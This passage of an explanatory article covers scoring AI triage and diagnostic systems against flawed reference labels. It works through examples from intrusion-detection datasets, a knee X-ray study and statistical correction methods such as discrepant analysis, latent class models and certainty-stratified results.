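The low error rate across all flows is a poor estimate of the risk of label errors in these 35 alerts. Detection tools pick out suspicious traffic, so an overlooked attack is far more likely to appear among alerts than in a random sample of flows.

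| Model | True positives (of 5) | False positives (of 30) | Total correct (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4 | 27 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 14 | 18 |

One wrong label could reverse the order of Claude and DeepSeek, and two could put Claude ahead of GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini would stay last unless at least six labels were wrong. The ranking is probably sound, because the four models finished in the same order on the other 100 alerts, which come from a dataset that keeps benign and malicious traffic in separate files. The exact scores on the 35 alerts are less reliable.

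Language models might also have memorized the timetable, which has been online for years. An example alert in the paper still has its original date and internal addresses. A model that had memorized the timetable could classify such an alert by time and address without examining the traffic, and would then repeat the mistakes in the labels.

Two analysts could check all 35 alerts against the raw packets in a day or two. They should start with any true positive that all four models missed.

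### Making a reference correctable

The audits were possible because the institute, unlike Microsoft with GUIDE, published its raw data, both packets and flows. But it had not published its labelling rules, so Liu and colleagues had to work them out before they could correct and release them. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 datasets, found that even designers who share raw data rarely share the code and settings behind the labels. Garcia and Valeros recommend publishing the labelling rules with every dataset.

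Each set of labels also needs a version number, which researchers should report with their scores. "CIC-IDS2017" can now mean the original, the 2021 correction, the 2022 correction or a further cleaned copy like Zaro's. *Reproducing Random Forest Efficacy in Detecting Port Scanning* (2023) tried to repeat earlier work and found that none of the studies using CIC-IDS2017 specified which of its eight files they used. Nobody can tell how a correction would affect those results. The old versions should stay available so researchers can reproduce earlier scores.

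A public list of errors should cover individual cases, because totals can hide mistakes that cancel out. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, compares the old and new labels of 15,366 documents. It changed 1,499 from "budget" to "invoice" and 1,846 from "invoice" to "budget". The totals for the two categories would show only a net change of 347. Each entry should also give the reason and evidence for the change, since a correction can be wrong too.

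After a correction, the designer should rescore earlier systems and publish both results. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) calls these original accuracy and corrected accuracy, and leaves out cases where reviewers could not find a clear answer. If only the labels have changed, the designer can calculate the new scores from each system's saved answers.

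CIC-IDS2017 needed more work because repairing the connections changed the flows themselves. A detector's saved answer about a leftover two-packet flow no longer matches anything in the dataset, so old detectors have to be rerun, and those trained on the faulty data have to be retrained. Liu and colleagues' public code includes scripts that measure the effect of the labelling errors alone, to help separate the causes of a change in score. SIABench would be much easier to correct because the alerts would stay the same and the models were not trained on its labels. Jajodia and colleagues could change a label and recalculate all four scores without rerunning any model.

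## A knee X-ray study rescored, and the statistics of an imperfect reference

Medicine has dealt with flawed reference answers for much longer than computer security has. Doctors judge a new test by comparing it with the best existing one, but any existing test can be wrong, even a biopsy or an autopsy. Statisticians have therefore developed ways to evaluate a test against an imperfect reference, and benchmark designers can apply them to security alerts. A medical study from November 2026 is also useful because it scores the same human answers against two sets of labels.

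### The same answers under two sets of labels

For *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays from a public, labelled collection. Each student did this twice, at least 28 days apart, once alone and once with advice from an AI system. The researchers had trained the system on other images from the same collection and deliberately made it mediocre. It matched the original labels on 35 of the 50 X-rays.

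The original labels classed 25 knees as healthy and 25 as diseased. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images again on a five-point scale, without seeing the original labels or anyone's answers. They met to settle their disagreements and placed 23 of the 50 images at grade 1, which means the signs of disease are doubtful. That left 27 clear images, 21 diseased and 6 healthy.

AI advice raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the original labels, a gain that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.002). Accuracy on the 27 clear images, scored against the panel's labels, was 78.4% without AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.178).

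The detailed results support a narrower conclusion than that the original labels were wrong and the benefit was not real. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of a correct answer with AI divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no effect.

| Labels | Images | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Original | 23 doubtful | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
| Original | 27 clear | 1.14 | 0.087 |
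| Panel | 27 clear | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, doubtful counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, doubtful counted as diseased | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the 27 clear images, the effect is about the same under either set of labels. The overall effect shrank mainly because the 23 doubtful images were dropped. After seeing the AI's advice on those doubtful images, the students switched to the original label 116 times and away from it 26 times. Whether that was an improvement depends on whether the original labels were right. When Baltay and colleagues gave all the doubtful images the same label, either healthy or diseased, the benefit was no longer significant.

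The AI may still have helped, despite the weaker result. The test on 27 images had less power than the one on 50, and its margin of error (odds ratios from 0.93 to 1.45) includes the original estimate of 1.23. Two other analyses of the clear images found a small benefit (p = 0.037 and p = 0.046).

The panel's labels cannot be treated as the truth either. Before the meeting, the three readers' agreement (kappa) was only 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on healthy versus diseased. Images with identical sets of ratings sometimes received different final grades. The panel also gave higher grades on average than the original labels, which may mean that its readers were stricter rather than more accurate. The study therefore shows that the conclusion depends on which experts supply the labels, but it does not show which experts were right.

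The AI was trained on the collection's labels, so it might have learned their mistakes. Baltay and colleagues found no sign of this. The AI matched the original label on 61% of the images where the panel disagreed with that label, and on 82% of the rest. But they had picked the images to balance the AI's missed cases and false alarms, so their result can't establish whether such systems usually share the errors in their training labels.

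An AI assistant for security analysts could produce the same pattern if it has learned from a company's past triage grades and the company scores its analysts against more of those grades. The assistant may seem most helpful on alerts such as authorised scans, where the grade depends on local convention. Flawed labels can also distort comparisons between people. In the X-ray study, more extraverted students were less accurate under the original labels, but this association disappeared under the panel's labels. A SOC manager who ranked analysts by their agreement with old tickets could be similarly misled.

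### Correcting for known error rates

If a designer knows how often the reference is wrong, simple arithmetic can correct a score. Take the earlier example of 1,000 invented alerts, in which the analysts caught 80 of 100 attacks and wrongly flagged 45 of 900 harmless alerts. Suppose that an AI system catches 90 of the attacks and raises 20 false alarms, and that its errors are independent of the analysts'. The designer sees only this table:

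| | Record: attack | Record: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: attack | 73 | 37 | 110 |
| System: harmless | 52 | 838 | 890 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The system's apparent sensitivity is 73 out of 125, or 58%. To correct it, the designer uses the fact that the analysts flag 5% of harmless alerts and 80% of attacks. Subtracting 5% of all 1,000 alerts from the 125 in the record leaves 75, which must be the number of attacks times 0.75 (the difference between 80% and 5%). There are therefore 100 attacks. Subtracting 5% of the system's 110 flags from the 73 that the record confirms leaves 67.5, which is the number of attacks the system caught times 0.75. It therefore caught 90. In general,

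true sensitivity = (b − f × t) / (r − f)

where b is the share of alerts that both flag, t the share that the system flags, r the share that the record flags, and f the record's false alarm rate.

The result depends heavily on f, the analysts' false alarm rate. If the designer assumes 4% instead of 5%, the corrected sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. At 6% it is 102%, which is impossible and shows that at least one assumption is wrong. When attacks are rare, a small change in the assumed false alarm rate changes whether a large share of the record's positives count as real attacks.

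A designer who knows the rates only roughly should try every plausible value. *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19* used a probability distribution instead, centred on a sensitivity of 97% for the laboratory test that served as the reference.

### Ranges without independence

The correction also assumes that the system and the analysts err independently. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, drops this assumption and works out every true score compatible with the data.

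The record marks 125 alerts as attacks, and the designer knows from the analysts' error rates that 80 of them are real and 45 are false alarms. The system flagged 73 of these 125 alerts. Between 28 and 73 of those it flagged are real attacks, since up to 45 could be false alarms. The system also flagged 37 alerts that the record marks as harmless, which could include any number of the 20 attacks that the analysts missed. In total, the system caught between 28 and 93 attacks.

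Obradović narrows the range by assuming that the system tends to repeat the reference's mistakes, meaning that it makes the same mistake in at least half of the cases where the reference is wrong. This lowers the upper end:

| Assumption about the system's errors | True sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Independent of the analysts' errors | 90% |
| None | 28% to 93% |
| Repeats at least half of the analysts' missed attacks | 28% to 83% |
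| Repeats at least half of their missed attacks and half of their false alarms | 28% to 60% |

All four rows come from the same 1,000 pairs of verdicts. If the system learned from the analysts' tickets, the last row may be the most realistic, and the corrected score of 90% would be far too high.

The range is much narrower when the record contains no false alarms, for example because a senior analyst has checked every escalated case. The record would then list 80 attacks, all real, and the system would have flagged 72 of them. It might also have caught some or all of the 20 attacks that the analysts missed, so its sensitivity would be between 72% and 92%.

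The same condition let Obradović conclude that a widely used rapid test for COVID-19 missed more infections than the manufacturer's final study suggested. The apparent miss rate in that study was 15.4%. If the laboratory reference never gave a false positive and caught 90% of infections, the true rate was between 20% and 23.9%.

Ranges can also show that a system may be better than its reference. If the reference has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and a new test agrees with it on 90% of positives and 90% of negatives in a balanced sample, the new test's true sensitivity and specificity could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Ordinary scoring treats the reference as perfect, so it can never show that a new test is better.

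A designer who only wants to rank two systems may need less information. *Confidence Bounds for the Sensitivity Lack of a Less Specific Diagnostic Test* (Mattner and Mattner, 2012) compares two tests for a gut bacterium on 256 specimens without knowing which patients had it. Testing the specimens directly gave 26 positives, and growing a culture first gave 42. If the culture test gave no more false positives than the direct test, its extra positives had to come from real infections. This assumption alone was enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the direct test caught at most 83% of cases. Similarly, if one AI system flags 20 more alerts than another without raising more false alarms, it must catch at least 20 more attacks.

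Rankings against a flawed reference are least reliable when only one of the systems being compared shares the reference's errors. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities only in that situation. The same situation may well arise when a benchmark compares a system trained on the SOC's tickets with a general-purpose language model.

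### Combining several judges

A designer can combine two or more imperfect judges by a fixed rule to build a better reference, called a composite reference, instead of correcting a single one. Suppose a second team of analysts grades the same 1,000 alerts, with the same error rates as the first team but independent errors. The designer can either require both teams to call an alert an attack or accept the word of either team. The table gives the average results under each rule for the AI system that really catches 90 attacks and raises 20 false alarms.

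| Reference | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First team only | 58% | 95.8% |
| Attack if both teams say so | 87% | 94.4% |
| Attack if either team says so | 48% | 97.3% |
| Truth | 90% | 97.8% |

The low apparent sensitivity came mainly from false alarms in the reference, and the stricter rule removes nearly all of them. The looser rule leaves few missed attacks among the alerts counted as harmless, so it gives a better estimate of specificity. A designer could reasonably use the stricter rule to estimate sensitivity and the looser one to estimate specificity.

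The second team helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If their errors were independent, the two teams would share about two false alarms. If they shared 20, perhaps because both relied on the same misleading threat report, the apparent sensitivity under the stricter rule would drop from 87% to 69%. If the second team confirmed whatever the first had written, the apparent sensitivity would stay at 58%.

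The system under test must not contribute to the reference it is scored against, because it would then earn credit for agreeing with itself. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, gives this as the reason for leaving the new test out of a composite reference. A SOC should therefore check whether its second opinion comes from a product built on the same language model as the system under test.

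### Re-examining only the disagreements

It takes less work to accept every case where the system and the record agree, and have someone review only the rest. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. The review of disputed permissions for office agents used this method, with one expert re-examining 20 disagreements.

The method leaves errors that an AI system shares with the record uncorrected, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. In the earlier example of two AI systems, system A made 40 mistakes and shared 3 of them with the record, while system B made 70 and shared 60. Reviewing the disagreements exposes 37 of A's mistakes but only 10 of B's.

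| | True accuracy | Accuracy against the record | Accuracy after reviewing disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 96.0% | 90.1% | 96.3% |
| System B | 93.0% | 98.5% | 99.0% |

The review corrects A's score almost completely but makes B's slightly worse, so the weaker system still comes first. A system that copied the record would have no disagreements to review and would keep its score of 100%.

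Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis because of this bias. Subtil and colleagues partly defend the method. They consider a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% for a condition that affects 10% of people. The reference and the test that settles disagreements each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. If all the errors are independent, their formulas give an apparent sensitivity of 56% against the reference alone and 94% after discrepant analysis. The second figure is too high but much closer to the true 90%. They add that overestimates matter more in medicine than in some other fields. Overestimates also matter a great deal in security, because a company may rely on a system's score when deciding to let it close alerts unsupervised.

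Researchers still use the method. For four common viruses, *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* retested only the specimens on which two tests disagreed, then scored both tests against the majority of the three results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* investigated disagreements but left the published scores unchanged, which is safer. A benchmark designer can likewise investigate disagreements to explain a system's errors without using them to revise its score.

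### Estimating the truth from agreement

Latent class models use no answer key. They treat the truth as a hidden variable and estimate it from the pattern of agreement among several judges, one of which can be the AI system. Three judges who each say "attack" or "harmless" can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. That is just enough to estimate seven unknowns: the share of cases that are attacks, and the sensitivity and specificity of each judge.

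The method works because judges with independent errors agree more often than chance only when they are all responding to the truth. For two judges,

share both flag − (share first flags × share second flags) = p × (1 − p) × J₁ × J₂

where p is the share of attacks and J is a judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In the example with two teams of analysts, the left-hand side is 0.05925 for the AI system and either team, and 0.050625 for the two teams. Multiplying the first two of these values and dividing by the third cancels the teams' J values and leaves p × (1 − p) times the square of the system's. The share of attacks, 10%, comes from how often all three judges flag the same alert. The system's J is therefore

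√(0.05925 × 0.05925 / 0.050625) / √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.878

which matches its true sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 97.8%.

Now suppose the system still misses 10 attacks and raises 20 false alarms, but shares more of these errors with the first team. The first team also misses 8 of the 10 attacks (instead of 2) and raises 15 of the 20 false alarms (instead of 1). The second team's errors remain independent.

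| Judge | True sensitivity | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if the system and first team share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| First team | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| Second team | 80% | 80% | 68% |

The model treats the extra agreement between the system and the first team as a sign of accuracy, and lowers its estimate of the second team's accuracy because that team disagrees with them. In the extreme case, where the system copies the first team's verdicts, the model estimates that both are perfect and that the second team has a sensitivity of 53%.

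The mistake doesn't show in the data, because with seven numbers and seven unknowns the model can fit both sets of verdicts exactly. With more judges, the model could account for some of the shared errors. But Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite studies in which models with different assumptions about shared errors all fitted the data well but gave different sensitivities and specificities. Subtil and colleagues found that allowing for shared errors that don't exist can distort the estimates as much as ignoring real ones.

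The hidden variable may also differ from the one the designer has in mind. *MetaBayesDTA* (Cerullo, Sutton and colleagues, 2022) explains that these models assume every test measures the same hidden condition. If one judge uses "malicious" to mean hostile intent and another uses it to mean actual harm, as the agent and the analysts at the university SOC seem to have done, there is no single condition for the model to estimate. And if all the judges respond to how suspicious an alert looks, the model will divide alerts into suspicious and ordinary ones and class a quiet intrusion as ordinary.

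### Scores by level of certainty

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) proposes reporting results separately for cases with more and less certain answers. It measures certainty by the share of experts who chose the majority label, and treats this share as the chance that another expert would choose it too. If three of five experts say "attack", a sixth should match the majority 60% of the time, only slightly more often than a coin toss would. On 100 such cases, the sixth expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more, so these cases are of little use for judging who is skilled.

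They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. These are the results for one question, whether the image shows a medical device such as a tube or pacemaker:

| Radiologists who chose the majority label | Images | Accuracy of Gemini 3 | Average accuracy of three other radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 62% | 67% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 77% | 90% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 72% | 98% |
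| All images | 500 | 72% | 93% |

The gap between Gemini 3 (a preview version) and the radiologists is 5 points on the least certain images and 26 on the most certain. For an enlarged heart, the model's overall F1 score is close to the radiologists' (0.66 against 0.68), but on the unanimous images it is half theirs (0.35 against 0.70). The comparison on unanimous images is less reliable, because only six of the 162 showed an enlarged heart. Elangovan and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the number of cases and the share of positives at each level of certainty.

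Reporting the knee study in this form would have made it easier to see that most of the benefit from the AI's advice depended on disputed labels. Under the original labels, seeing the advice improved accuracy by 2.5 points on the clear images and 7.7 points on the doubtful ones.

In security, analysts can all agree and still be wrong. Five analysts may all dismiss an intrusion that looks like routine maintenance, and a system that detects it would then lose a point on the cases whose labels are trusted most. Splitting results by agreement shows where experts differ, but it doesn't detect errors that all of them make.

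### A procedure for a security benchmark

To find shared errors, reviewers have to check some of the cases on which everyone agrees. A designer can keep the workload reasonable by having them review every alert that either the system or the record flagged, and a random sample of those that both closed. The reviewers should work independently and without seeing earlier verdicts, as in the adjudication procedure for university tickets.

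For the AI system in the earlier example, they would review 162 flagged alerts and, say, 200 of the 838 that both closed. At 15 minutes per alert, this takes each reviewer about 90 hours. Suppose that they cannot settle six cases and reach these verdicts:

| Earlier verdicts | Alerts | Reviewed | Attack | Harmless | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 73 | 73 | 72 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the system flagged | 37 | 37 | 15 | 16 | 6 |
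| Only the record flagged | 52 | 52 | 8 | 44 | 0 |
| Both closed | 838 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The reviewers have confirmed 95 attacks. The six undecided alerts may also be attacks, and so may some of the 638 alerts that nobody reviewed. If the 838 closed alerts contained 11 attacks or more, a random sample of 200 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time, so the designer can take 10 as a reasonable upper limit. That puts the total between 95 and 111.

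The next step is to estimate the record's error rates. The analysts caught 80 attacks, so their sensitivity is between 72% (80 of 111) and 84% (80 of 95). They raised 45 false alarms, which gives a specificity of about 95%.

The system caught 87 confirmed attacks. If the undecided alerts are harmless and both sides missed another 10 attacks, its sensitivity is 87 out of 105, or 83%. If the undecided alerts are attacks and nothing else was missed, its sensitivity is 93 out of 101, or 92%. The designer can therefore report a sensitivity of 83% to 92% and a precision of 79% to 85%, alongside the 58% sensitivity against the uncorrected record.

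The ranges for the system and the analysts overlap slightly, but the system caught more of these attacks in every scenario, because any attack that both missed counts equally against both. We can be less sure that it would also do better on future alerts. It caught 15 confirmed attacks that the analysts missed, and they caught 8 that it missed. Two equally good defenders would differ by at least this much about a fifth of the time. If the six undecided alerts were all attacks, the count would be 21 to 8, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

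Including agreements in the review matters most for a system that copies the record. Such a system never disagrees with the record, so discrepant analysis would leave nothing to review. Under this procedure, the reviewers would examine all 125 alerts flagged by both the system and the record, and find the 45 false alarms. They would also examine a random 200 of the 875 alerts closed by both, which would contain four or five of the 20 missed attacks on average.

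The designer can reuse the labels to score another system on the same alerts. Reviewers then need to check only the unreviewed alerts that the new system flags. The range depends on the reviewers' definite verdicts being right, so the designer should also publish how often the reviewers agreed before they discussed a case.

The procedure works less well when attacks are very rare. Suppose both sides closed a million alerts instead of 838, and the reviewers again found no attacks in a sample of 200. Up to about 1.5% of the closed alerts, or 15,000, could still be attacks, and the system's sensitivity could be anywhere from under 1% to 92%. The designer can narrow this range by sampling more heavily from closed alerts that another detection tool rates as risky, and weighting each reviewed alert to account for its chance of selection. That tool will miss some attacks too, so a SOC with this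 many alerts should also inject staged attacks and measure directly how many the system catches.
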